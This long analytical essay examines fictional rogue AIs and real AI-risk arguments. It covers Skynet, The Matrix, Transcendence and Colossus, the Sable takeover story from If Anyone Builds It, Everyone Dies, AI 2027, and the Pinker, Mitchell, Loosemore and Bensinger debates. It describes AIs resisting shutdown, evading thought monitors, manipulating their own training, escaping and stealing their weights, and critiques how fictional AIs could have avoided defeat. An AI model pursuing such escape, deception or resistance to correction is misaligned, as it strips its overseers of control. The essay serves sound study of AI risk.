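In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer skluug argues that worries about real AI are much closer to *Terminator* than AI safety advocates like to admit. Those advocates often complain about Skynet's motive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that nobody on the sane side of the argument expects computer chips to develop a spontaneous desire to harm people.

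But skluug points out that Skynet has no such desire. In the first film, it sees all people as a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fights back. Omohundro's chess robot had the same reason to guard its off switch. Even Vice's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* describes the nuclear strike as self-defence by a machine that humans planned to shut down. Skluug suggests that critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives an impassioned speech comparing humanity to a plague.

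In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias says that the AI risk in the films is the nuclear war, which happens offscreen, rather than Schwarzenegger's android. He quotes a conversation from *Terminator 2* in which John Connor asks why Skynet would attack Russia, which is friendly by then. The android explains that the Russian counterattack will eliminate Skynet's enemies in America.

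Skynet's cleverest move is to fire missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack destroys the people in America who are trying to switch it off. The plan depends on Skynet correctly predicting how Russian commanders will respond, and on its own hardware surviving their response. With only minutes left, a good human strategist might not find a better plan, but might have avoided getting into that position. Computers from Skynet's manufacturer had been flying American bombers with a perfect record, and everyone trusted them. Skynet could have kept behaving like those computers until nobody was able to turn it off.

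Skynet's use of androids is also easier to justify than it seems. Fans point out that the survivors hide in places built for human bodies, with stairs, cellars and locked doors, where a roughly human-shaped machine can follow them. A disguise may also get it past the sentries. Skynet has aircraft and tanks for open ground. But Reese says some of its machines already see in infrared, and if they can find hideouts by their heat, Skynet has less need for spies.

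Reese also says that these machines are "not too bright". Skynet might have limited their intelligence on purpose, because a brilliant machine could develop goals of its own and turn on Skynet, as Skynet turned on the people who built it. The longer cut of *Terminator 2* supports this explanation. In it, the android says that Skynet switches off its ability to learn before sending it out alone, and Sarah concludes that Skynet doesn't want it thinking too much. Some fans use the same fear to explain why Skynet has no backup copies, since a copy could become a rival, but this explanation doesn't appear in the first two films.

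Skluug concedes that the war is "a broadly fair fight" and that the machines never do anything particularly clever, but adds that there would be no film if people stood no chance. Skluug thinks anyone who raises this objection should conclude that the real danger is worse than *Terminator*, rather than unlike it. That follows only if real AI becomes as capable as Skynet is supposed to be. The defence works for Skynet's motive and first strike, but it doesn't explain the thirty years that follow.

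### People as batteries

In *The Matrix* (1999), people have blocked out the sun to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines respond by growing people in pods, occupying their minds with a simulated world and using their bodies for energy. Rob Bensinger, a researcher at MIRI, said "humans make terrible batteries!" when he picked the film as his least favourite about AI in CBS News' *When Hollywood does AI, it's fun but farfetched*.

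Machines can't gain energy by feeding human prisoners and collecting their body heat. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, at 4,184 joules per kilocalorie. Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 97 joules a second, or roughly 100 watts. Someone who lies still and keeps a steady weight gives off nearly all of that energy as heat, so the machines must supply at least as much energy in food as they get back.

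They would also lose most of it if they wanted electricity. Even a perfect engine can convert only a fraction of heat into useful work, and the limit is

1 − *T*cold / *T*hot,

where the temperatures are in kelvins, counted from absolute zero. A human body is at about 310 K and a cool room at about 293 K, so the limit is 1 − 293/310, or 5.5%. Each person would yield 5 or 6 watts at best, before the machines had spent anything on pumps, pods or the simulation. If they burnt the same food in a power station with an efficiency of 40%, they would get about 40 watts and have no prisoners to guard.

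The explanation given in The Matrix doesn't make farming humans for energy more plausible. Morpheus, the rebel leader, says a body produces over 25,000 British thermal units of heat, but he doesn't say over what period. That is about 26 million joules, which a 100-watt body takes three days to give off. He says the machines feed the dead to the living, although one body would keep another person alive for only a few months. He also says they combine human heat with a form of fusion. A civilisation that has fusion has little reason to collect 5 watts from a prisoner who may escape and start a rebellion.

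This doesn't necessarily make the machines stupid. If human bodies produce spare energy in the world of the film, the machines are behaving sensibly and the physics is wrong. Morpheus may also have misunderstood what the machines use people for, since he admits that the rebels know only bits and pieces of their history. But in the first sequel, when the hero says that the machines need people to survive, the program that designed the simulation doesn't deny it. It answers that there are levels of survival the machines are prepared to accept.

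### Beaten by old source code

At first, the AI in *Transcendence* (2014) acts more intelligently than most fictional rogue AIs. Will Caster, a dying scientist, has his mind copied into a computer, and his wife Evelyn connects it to the internet. His intelligence becomes "vastly greater than any human's", according to Locus' *The Colossus of Northern California* (2014), and he appears to be omniscient, omnipotent and invulnerable. He spreads himself across the internet so that nobody can simply switch him off, raises money on the stock market, and builds microscopic machines that can repair solar cells and human bodies.

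Then his opponents beat him with a virus they reverse-engineered from his source code. Claire Evans calls this "a folly" in Vice's *The Pop Singularity of ‘Transcendence’*, partly because many of the building blocks of AI are black boxes whose inner workings nobody can read. This makes the virus harder to write, but not impossible, since attackers can sometimes find an input that breaks a system without understanding how it works.

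Her other, more damaging reason is that such an intelligence would have rearranged its own programming long before. A virus exploits particular features of a program, so one based on old code may fail once those features have changed. Caster can rebuild matter atom by atom, and a former colleague who knows his original code is helping his enemies, so changing that code should have been one of the first things he did.

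Caster realizes that Evelyn is carrying the virus, and he finally accepts it because she begs him to save their friend's life. He makes that choice out of love, so it is not a failure of intelligence, but leaving himself vulnerable to the virus was.

The Entity, the AI in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023), has the same weakness. AISafety.info lists the film among stories in which an AI explicitly tries to take over the world. The Entity can alter almost any digital record and imitate a colleague's voice over the radio. It predicts people so well that intelligence agencies have begun copying their files onto paper. But its original source code is in a sunken submarine, in a chamber that opens with a two-part key, and whoever gets the code may be able to control or destroy the Entity. Its human helper spends the film chasing the complete key, even though destroying either half might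 have been enough to protect the Entity.

The Entity can't physically reach the submarine, but it could rewrite itself so that the old code there was useless to its enemies. It still hasn't done so in the 2025 sequel, *The Final Reckoning*, where the heroes attack it by combining the recovered code with a virus, the same method that worked on Caster eleven years earlier.

### A machine that acts competently

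*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel, gives its machine a sensible plan. The American government seals a computer called Colossus inside a mountain, with its own power supply, and puts it in charge of the country's nuclear missiles. Colossus detects a similar Soviet machine, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles, and the governments soon reconnect the two computers.

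From then on, Colossus uses about as much force as it needs to make people obey. It decides that Guardian's designer is redundant and has him killed, but it keeps its own designer, Charles Forbin, alive and under constant watch. Capek's robots never made such a distinction. Frightened officials with guns carry out Colossus's orders, so it doesn't need an android army.

Colossus can still be wrong about people. Forbin pretends that a colleague is his mistress to get some hours without surveillance, which he uses to plan a revolt. The rebels secretly begin to disable the missiles during routine maintenance. Colossus watches without comment, then detonates two of the missiles in their silos. Believing the lie about the mistress does it no harm, because it still controls the weapons and checks whether they work.

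In the film, Colossus's makers want it to prevent war, and it does, but it also takes over the world, which nobody asked it to do. It succeeds without doing anything that requires superhuman brilliance. A ruthless general who controlled the same missiles and couldn't be removed might follow much the same plan. Colossus is frightening mostly because of the power people gave it before they knew what it would do.

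### Which complaints are about intelligence

Experts who dislike films about AI often object to the machine's motive rather than its intelligence. In the CBS News article, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni faults *The Terminator* because it "feeds the stereotype of evil robots". Zador and LeCun, writing in Scientific American, ask why a sentient AI would want to take over the world at all. But a machine could pursue an absurd motive brilliantly, and one with a believable motive, like Skynet, can still pursue it badly.

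Thomas Dietterich, another computer scientist, objects to the lone inventor in *Ex Machina* (2015) because he expects AI to need vast resources: "Think Google, and not two guys in a garage." His complaint is about the plot. The objection that Skynet could never have built a time machine is also about the plot, but the objection that it used one foolishly is about its intelligence. Bensinger's complaint about the batteries is mainly about physics. The Terminators' human shape might be poor engineering, but it is only weak evidence of stupidity because the shape has real uses.

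In the complaints about intelligence that survive the defences, each AI had the means to avoid the danger, and an ordinary viewer can see how. The robots kill the only people who can make more robots, Skynet sends its assassins to different years, and Caster and the Entity leave behind old code that their enemies can use against them.

A machine without these faults wouldn't necessarily win. The writer James Barrat, quoted in Vice, says that everywhere outside Hollywood the AI "would mop the floor with the humans". The films can't support so strong a claim, because a flawless planner may still lack missiles, factories or time. But fixing a fault in the machine's intelligence changes the story more than fixing the other kinds of fault. *The Matrix* could give its machines a better reason to keep people in pods without changing the rebels' chances. If Caster had rewritten his code, his enemies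 would have needed another way to win, which is one reason a screenwriter might not have him do it.

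## Why stories make AI villains beatable, and what scenarios can show

Writers make AI villains beatable for two main reasons. They can't work out what a much cleverer mind would do, and a villain that acted that way would often end the story too soon.

### The author's limit

Early in his career, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee that becomes intelligent through a link to a computer. The obvious next step was a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. When Vinge tried to write one, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to agree. He thought that anyone who imagines a mind greater than our own reaches a point where extrapolation breaks down, and he called that point a kind of singularity.

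Yudkowsky restated the lesson as Vinge's Law, which says that a character can't be significantly smarter than the author. The author would have to be that smart to know what such a character would think.

Vinge advised writers to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children, in disguise, or senile. In his *Zones of Thought* novels, he instead makes physics limit intelligence, even for machines. The limit is lower closer to the galaxy's centre, so he can set a plot where no superintelligence could function.

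Yudkowsky describes some tricks for making a character a little smarter than the author. A novelist who discovers in chapter nine that the hero needs a wrench can go back and leave one in chapter two, so that the hero seems to improvise brilliantly. The novelist can also pick a puzzle with a known solution, or make a clever-sounding plan work, though such plans often fail in real life. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. But these tricks only make a character quicker or luckier, and an author still can't write a thought that he or she is unable to have.

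Vinge's Law explains why fictional superintelligences seldom amaze anyone, but not why they blunder, since an ordinary person can see that Capek's robots should have kept a scientist alive. When a writer leaves in a mistake the audience can spot, it is often because the plot needs it.

### The plot's need

A 2026 post on the blog TechnoLlama compares AI in science fiction to magic in fantasy, which usually has limits because unlimited magic would solve every problem. If the ship's computer in *Star Trek* could instantly work out the best response to every attack, the crew would have nothing to do. The computers in *Project Hail Mary* are not very intelligent, so that the hero's cleverness impresses us. Other writers ban thinking machines, as Frank Herbert did in *Dune*, or make them roughly human, like the android Data in *Star Trek*.

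An AI helper that is too capable leaves the heroes with nothing to do. The problem is worse when the AI is the villain, because such a capable AI would kill the heroes in the opening scene. The writer therefore has to give it a weakness, and the easiest way to do that is to have it make a mistake.

The blog's author points out that some fictional machines are dim simply because writers tend to copy the computers of their own time, and thinks most fictional AIs are now less useful than any leading model of 2026. A story doesn't have to end in human victory. *Colossus* ends with the machine in charge, and a novelist could begin after the defeat and follow the survivors. But a story in which everyone suddenly dies for reasons nobody understands would be hard to make into a two-hour film.

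### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess suggests that we can predict some things about a smarter mind despite Vinge's Law. A weak player can be almost certain of losing to a strong one without knowing how it will happen. Being confident of the result without knowing the moves is called *Vingean uncertainty*.

Chess ratings put numbers on the confidence. In the Elo system, a player with rating *R*_A who faces an opponent with rating *R*_B can expect this share of the points, where a win is worth 1 and a draw ½:

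*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1, so *E* = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If it is 800 points higher, the exponent is −2, so *E* = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The chess program Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549, and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, is rated 2853. The formula gives Stockfish about 0.98 of the points against him, though it is rather crude for such large gaps. If Carlsen could reliably predict Stockfish's moves, he could play those moves himself and be just as good.

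We can forecast the result of a game better than the moves that lead to it. Suppose a spectator watching Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gives each of its 20 legal moves a 5% chance. A second machine picks its moves at random with those same chances. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but she expects Deep Blue to win and the random one to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought was bad, she has probably missed something, whereas the same move from the random machine is probably just bad.

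Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, apply this to the real world in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that as AIs get smarter, it becomes harder to predict what they will do but easier to predict that they will get what they are steering towards.

The analogy holds outside games only if we know roughly what the AI's goal is, as we know that a chess program's goal is checkmate. The contest must also reward skill. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses well enough to draw with a superintelligence, and no amount of intelligence helps much in a lottery.

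A stronger player can also lose if the weaker side starts too far ahead. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* reports that Stockfish, starting without its queen, could not reliably beat the essay's amateur author. Readers objected that Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps for a weak player. LeelaQueenOdds, a program trained to exploit human mistakes, plays far better without its queen than Stockfish does, at about the level of a strong amateur or a master, depending on how much time the players have. Another reader pointed out that a clever agent with few resources would put off the fight while it made allies, hid and gathered strength, none of which chess allows.

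The weaker side must also lack comparable help. In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that a person using a powerful chess program would have a much fairer game against another program. If everyone had a superhuman assistant, people could ask theirs how to stop a rogue one. This would work only if the assistants were loyal and roughly as capable as the rogue.

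Elo ratings are based on the results of many games, and nobody has a comparable record of AIs trying to take over the world. The formula shows that we can predict a winner without predicting the moves, but we can't use it to estimate the odds of a takeover.

### Why films are poor evidence

People who know intelligent machines mainly from fiction may forecast what a plot would require. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called this *good-story bias*. He argued that if films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories, because they feel familiar. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct, without warning and with no other civilization to replace it. He wrote that this might be much more likely than heroes driving off an army of robots, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch".

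Bostrom's remedy for good-story bias is to give more weight to boring futures and less to exciting ones. He thought this might raise our estimate of the total risk of existential catastrophe. Whether it does depends on which boring futures we consider, since some are safe. Films rarely show engineers finding a fault in an AI and fixing it within days, for example. The bias is a reason to doubt both the dramatic uprising and the last-minute rescue, but we can't infer from it whether the boring alternative is extinction or ordinary life.

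Some sceptics use a similar argument against the pessimists. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that scary stories draw larger audiences than happy ones, so companies and commentators have learned to attract attention by predicting an apocalypse. That is a reason to be suspicious of how often we hear such predictions, but it doesn't make them false.

Yudkowsky gave a related warning in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He was tired of people answering "Suppose we build a very smart AI" with "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" They treated the film like a case from history, even though they didn't believe its events had happened.

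A story also leaves out its author's uncertainty. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword onto an alien ship with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Nobody would want to read a novel like that, so a novelist picks one weapon, and then thousands of other details, whatever the evidence. Yudkowsky calls the future in *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition", meaning it would take about 100 yes-or-no answers to single it out from all the alternatives. Someone who starts by asking whether AIs will keep us in pods has already assumed most of those answers.

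Yudkowsky even caught himself doing this. Someone had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in one of Vinge's novels, as a sign that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer links to make people much smarter. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

His rule applies to comforting examples as well as frightening ones. Skynet's story is not evidence that a real AI would rebel, or that we would defeat one that did.

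### Sable

Yudkowsky has nevertheless used fiction to argue about AI. The middle part of his book with Soares tells how an AI called Sable kills everyone. Galvanic, the company that made it, has found that Sable thinks better on more processors, so the company gives it some hard mathematical problems and runs it on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video version of the story, quotes the book's arithmetic. Sable thinks in long lists of numbers instead of words, and each processor gets through a hundred lists a second. Together, the processors get through over a trillion lists in sixteen hours. If each list were worth only one word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 14,000 years to match that.

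Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it holds back to avoid attention. That ability looked like science fiction when the book came out in September 2025. Claude and Alpöge had a proof fourteen months later, and they announced it.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, summarizes the rest of the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape and uses a smaller AI to monitor its thoughts. But Sable develops a new way of thinking that the safeguards don't recognize, and decides to escape. It solves some of the problems in a way that makes Galvanic's next round of training strengthen its wish to escape, and that wish carries over to the public version. Copies of that version find each other, steal the full Sable from Galvanic, and run it on computers they rent with stolen cryptocurrency.

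Sable avoids the mistake of Capek's robots by not killing everyone while it still needs people to keep the power on. It releases a virus that feels like a mild cold but gives people an average of twelve different cancers a month later. Desperate for cures, humanity gives Sable enormous amounts of computing power and lets barely monitored AI run more and more of the economy. Once Sable has enough robots, or has invented nanotechnology, it either kills the remaining people directly or lets them die as a side effect of its factories.

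Yudkowsky and Soares don't present their story as a forecast. In *Resources for Part II*, they warn that each choice in the story may seem plausible, but that a few of these choices together make the path very unlikely. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they defend the story as one of many routes to the same end. They call it "more plausible, and thus less realistic" because they expect the real future to be full of strange details that readers wouldn't accept in fiction.

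They also shaped the story for its readers, much as a screenwriter would. They made Galvanic fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable", according to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario because a faster one would have felt less plausible. They are open about these choices, but a reader who finds the story convincing may partly be responding to good storytelling.

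Reviewers mostly attacked the story's assumptions. Alexander called it "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He objected most to the technique that makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more processors, which he thought had been invented to make one AI suddenly dangerous. The makers of the video removed the technique. Their Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in text, as current models do, and it still escapes. The video shows that the plot doesn't need the technique, though not that the plot is likely to happen.

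In *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier complained that the book hardly defends fast takeoff, the idea that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it. If progress is more gradual, people will have chances to catch dangerous systems and learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but this didn't persuade Collier.

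The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, described the argument as urgent but poorly developed. In *Book Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the claim in the book's title after adding "probably" before "dies".

### AI 2027

Alexander preferred *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with Kokotajlo and others, which describes how AI could progress from simple agents to misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027. He calls it a "boring story", and means this as praise. In it, an AI gradually becomes misaligned while its makers test it. They release it anyway for the usual commercial reasons, and people slowly hand it control of the economy because doing so is profitable.

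Collier also thought *AI 2027* was more believable, although she considers it a relatively extreme view. In it, several competing AIs become more capable and more eager for power over years. In a comment quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she said that its humans fail for "pretty plausible, conditional, human reasons", and not because success was logically impossible. Readers of *AI 2027* can therefore ask which decision people should have made differently, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want readers of the Sable story to conclude that no decision made after building superintelligence would have helped.

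Some people were still sceptical of a more ordinary plot. One reader of Astral Codex Ten joked that the effective altruism movement, which includes many people worried about AI, was entering its "Heaven's Gate chapter", a reference to a cult whose members killed themselves in 1997. Another sceptic offered to bet up to $10,000 that AI wouldn't progress so quickly.

### The resemblance to films

Lee thinks it is silly to dismiss a forecast just because it sounds like science fiction, since self-driving cars once did too. He objects that predictions of doom simplify events the way film plots do. In *The Imitation Game*, the mathematician Alan Turing has an idea in a bar, runs back to his machine and breaks a German code within minutes. In reality, thousands of people worked on the codes at Bletchley Park, and Turing and his colleagues spent months improving their methods.

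Lee mainly criticizes the scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A "seed AI" designs a better version of itself, which then designs a better one, until a single system becomes powerful enough to control the world, perhaps within days. Lee compares this to a Hollywood plot in which a turning point produces a lone supervillain. He agrees that AI already helps improve AI, but says the process is gradual and involves many people. Meta used its Llama models in more than 30 ways to prepare training data for Llama 3.1, yet it credited 736 people with making that model, compared with about 170 for Llama 2.

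Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, two other writers on AI risk, imagine billions of AI systems gradually becoming richer and more powerful than people, rather than a lone villain. Lee suspects that they have given their AIs human traits such as greed and ambition, as films do. He wrote in 2024 that real systems had no long-term plans and that ChatGPT started afresh with every conversation. His objection is weaker now that agents pursue goals through long tasks. And if instrumental convergence holds, an AI could seek wealth and power without being greedy.

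He also thinks that an AI too brilliant to explain itself resembles the misunderstood genius of the movies. Turing could teach his methods to others, and Lee expects a superhuman AI to make its advice understandable too. The Riemann proof counts against this, because several proof-checkers have confirmed it but nobody has a version that a person could read.

When a forecast resembles a film, we should check it for good-story bias, but the resemblance doesn't make the forecast false. Lee's best arguments, that progress is gradual and that no single system will have all the power, don't depend on any comparison with films.

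### Plans that readers can follow

When an author describes a takeover in detail, readers who can follow the plan can usually think of a way to stop it. The author can reply that a real superintelligence would have a better plan, one that nobody can imagine, but then readers have nothing to check.

The engineer Alan Winfield, quoted in Scientific American, criticizes the kind of plan that readers can follow by listing what would have to happen: we build an AI equivalent to a human, it comes to understand how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts to consume resources, and we fail to pull the plug. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3%.

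Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any one path is unlikely, but they think nearly all paths end the same way. A hundred paths with a 0.5% chance each would add up to 50%, provided that only one of them could happen. An outcome can therefore be likely even if each path to it is unlikely, but one story can't show that the other ninety-nine paths exist. Yudkowsky and Soares say they had no room for even ten stories, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of their book.

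Being able to follow a plan also doesn't mean being able to stop it. A chess book may explain a forced checkmate in three moves clearly enough for a child to follow, but the losing player still has no defence. A fraud may look obvious once explained, even though the victim never suspected anything. Readers of the Sable story know from the title that everyone dies, while Galvanic's staff see only a promising new model.

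Even so, some readers will find a step that Galvanic could easily have blocked, which shows that this plan might fail. A defender of the scenario can answer that a real superintelligence would have noticed the weakness and done something else. That may be true, but it leads to the other half of the dilemma.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has often heard this answer. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him complaining that people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful artificial general intelligence will be. "That is not an argument," he says. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he imagines showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who would understand it so little that he couldn't tell what it was unable to do. Brooks thinks we are in the same position when people describe a sufficiently advanced AI, because we can't prove that anything is beyond it.

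Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company and so have an interest in the question, make a similar complaint about Sable's motives in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the friendly behaviour of today's AIs as weak evidence of what those AIs really want. They argue that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison has some merit, but nobody has the experience with superintelligences that we have with people who share food.

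Chess offers a partial solution. People trust Stockfish because it keeps winning, not because they have followed its reasoning. Someone who says that an AI could outwit us in ways we can't foresee could likewise test the AI against people who are trying to resist it, such as the defenders of a computer network. Repeated losses would be evidence that the AI couldn't take over the world, though wins wouldn't prove that it could.

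Detailed scenarios can help even when the plan in them would fail. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, Finn (2025) argues that telling a story forces a writer to answer questions that are easy to skip in the abstract, such as who pays for a new machine, whether it needs to be plugged in, and what happens if someone drops toast into it. Sable needs to be plugged in, which is why it keeps people alive for so long. Alexander could object to Sable's extra processors only because Yudkowsky and Soares had to explain where its sudden ability came from.

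Dates make a scenario easier to check. By the end of 2027, we will know whether AI progressed as fast as *AI 2027* describes. If it did, that would support the forecast of progress but not necessarily the claim that the machines would win, and if progress was slower, the danger might still come later. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He counts this against Yudkowsky's record, but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

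## Whether a very capable AI could misunderstand its orders

The best-known example of an AI with a disastrous goal is the paperclip maximizer. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask* recounts how Bostrom, in 2003, imagined a superintelligent robot programmed to make paperclips that eventually turns the whole world into a paperclip factory. Many people find this as silly as anything Skynet does, because a machine able to overpower humanity should also be able to work out that the people who wanted paperclips didn't want to die for them.

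Sceptics have based several arguments on this reaction. Some are about what the machine would understand and others are about what it would do with that understanding, so a good answer to one may not answer another.

### Pinker's "artificial stupidity"

In Popular Science, Steven Pinker argues that the paperclip story refutes itself because it depends on two premises. One is that people are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but would give it control of the universe without testing it. The other is that the AI can rewire brains and turn one element into another, yet causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He compares the AI to a robot in the television comedy *Get Smart* that hears "Kill the light" and shoots the lamp.

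Pinker argues that engineers couldn't forget to give an AI the ability to balance conflicting goals, because that ability is intelligence, as is the ability to work out what a speaker means in context. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes his conclusion that a system which pursued paperclips and ignored everything else would be "artificially stupid". In a letter published in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he added that nobody builds a complex machine to do one thing regardless of the consequences, noting that even his food processor has a safety guard.

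But Pinker also believes that intelligence doesn't supply goals, and he has used this to challenge other people's predictions. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker, Deutsch predicted that a truly general AI would revolt if we enslaved it. Pinker asked why a powerful computer would care whether it was a slave. It's a good question, but by the same reasoning a powerful computer need not care what happens to us, because a machine can only balance the goals it has, and our survival isn't automatically one of them.

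### Mitchell on common sense

Melanie Mitchell raises a more fundamental objection, because she doubts that intelligence can be separated so easily from goals. In a 2019 opinion piece for The New York Times, she discussed an example of Stuart Russell's in which people ask an AI to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level and the AI decides to get rid of the people. She found it implausible that a machine could be superintelligent but lack any common sense about such a request. She sees human intelligence as a tightly connected system in which knowledge, emotions, values and a sense of self depend on one another, and there is no known example of a mind that lost most of these and remained highly intelligent.

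For years, it was easy to show that real machines were stupid. In Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), Pinker described asking ChatGPT whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. It answered that nobody had specified this. Pinker concluded that ChatGPT had never come across a text spelling out that dead people stay dead, and so didn't grasp it. He also predicted that human feedback would make such blunders rarer but never eliminate them. Current models answer the Mabel question easily.

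An AI that couldn't answer a common-sense question would have been hopeless at planning a takeover. Such blunders were a good reason to think that a takeover was not imminent, but they gave little evidence of how an AI that didn't make them would behave. If Mitchell is right that common sense and values are closely connected, AIs should have become better behaved as they gained common sense.

An AI of middling ability could also do great harm by honestly misunderstanding its orders. One commenter on the website LessWrong gave the example of the doctors in Molière's plays, who bled their patients without meaning to hurt them. Harming a patient takes much less skill than knowing what will cure one. The same may be true of running a country, so an AI could become able to wreck one before it could tell that it was doing so.

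### Loosemore's contradiction

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that the AI in these stories is incoherent as well as unlikely. His title refers to an AI that tries to maximize human happiness by putting everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. In a version he quotes from MIRI, the AI rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarked that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this.

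He blamed a type of design he called Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine stores its knowledge as statements made of symbols, reasons from them by rules, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. If it is intelligent, it must know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its more abstract symbols may not match anything definite in the world, its probabilities may be off, and limited time forces it to cut some searches short.

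The story works only if the machine dismisses its programmers when they object to the dopamine plan and tell it that a design error has led it to a conclusion they never intended. Loosemore called this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", because the machine treats its conclusion as beyond question. Since the machine also knows that it is fallible, it contradicts itself. He expected a superintelligence to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account. In the new design, many weak constraints would influence each decision, so no single badly worded goal could dominate. He pointed out that about seven billion human minds already worked this way, whereas nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical sort.

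Loosemore is right that a superintelligence should doubt its own reasoning, but how it should interpret the programmers' protest depends on its goal. If its goal is to do what they meant, the protest is strong evidence that it has made a mistake. If its goal is to maximize the activity of certain brain cells, the protest shows only that the programmers wish they had given it a different goal. A machine with this second goal can seriously doubt whether dopamine drips will work, test them carefully, and still install them despite the protest.

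Loosemore also criticized Yudkowsky's treatment of a proposed safeguard, extra code that makes the AI check its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI that maximized the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine that is supposed to consult people before acting would rewire them first. He has a point if the code forbids all action until the programmers agree. But a safeguard that sounds similar in English might only reward the machine for their agreement, and then rewiring them may be the surest way to get it.

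Loosemore's target was also rather narrow. The literal-minded "Golem Genie" he attacked comes from Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which explicitly assumes a future AI with a utility function. Loosemore was right that engineers could build minds differently. Today's language models, which spread their knowledge across billions of adjustable numbers, are more like his alternative than like a logical AI, and they do take context into account. This makes them a fair test of his belief that such a design would make an AI safe.

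### The genie knows, but doesn't care

In *The genie knows but doesn't care*, Rob Bensinger replied to Loosemore that a superintelligence could understand exactly what someone meant and have no interest in doing it. He imagined a man who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man overlooks this possibility. He reasons that the disaster can't have happened, because a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand him and powerful enough to help, and nobody built it to hate him.

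Bensinger argued that programmers can't solve the problem just by telling the AI to do what they mean, because somebody has to write its first goals before it is clever enough to understand that instruction. The programmers can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write those goals. If they make a small error, the AI may later understand the error better than they do, and even predict how much they will regret it. But it will use the goals it already has to decide whether to correct the error.

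Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which describes an imaginary device that resets time until the user's wish comes true. The device has a regret button, and it strongly avoids any future in which the user presses that button. When a wish goes wrong, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills him first. The device has done what its designers specified, since he never pressed the button. It doesn't understand anything, and teaching it English wouldn't help unless someone also changed what it selects for.

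In the discussion below Bensinger's essay, a commenter explained the difference with a program that moves a tennis racket and is supposed to hit the ball back. The program correctly uses Newton's laws to calculate where the ball will go, but it always dodges the ball because somebody gave it the wrong instruction about what to do with the answer. Improving its physics would make it better at dodging.

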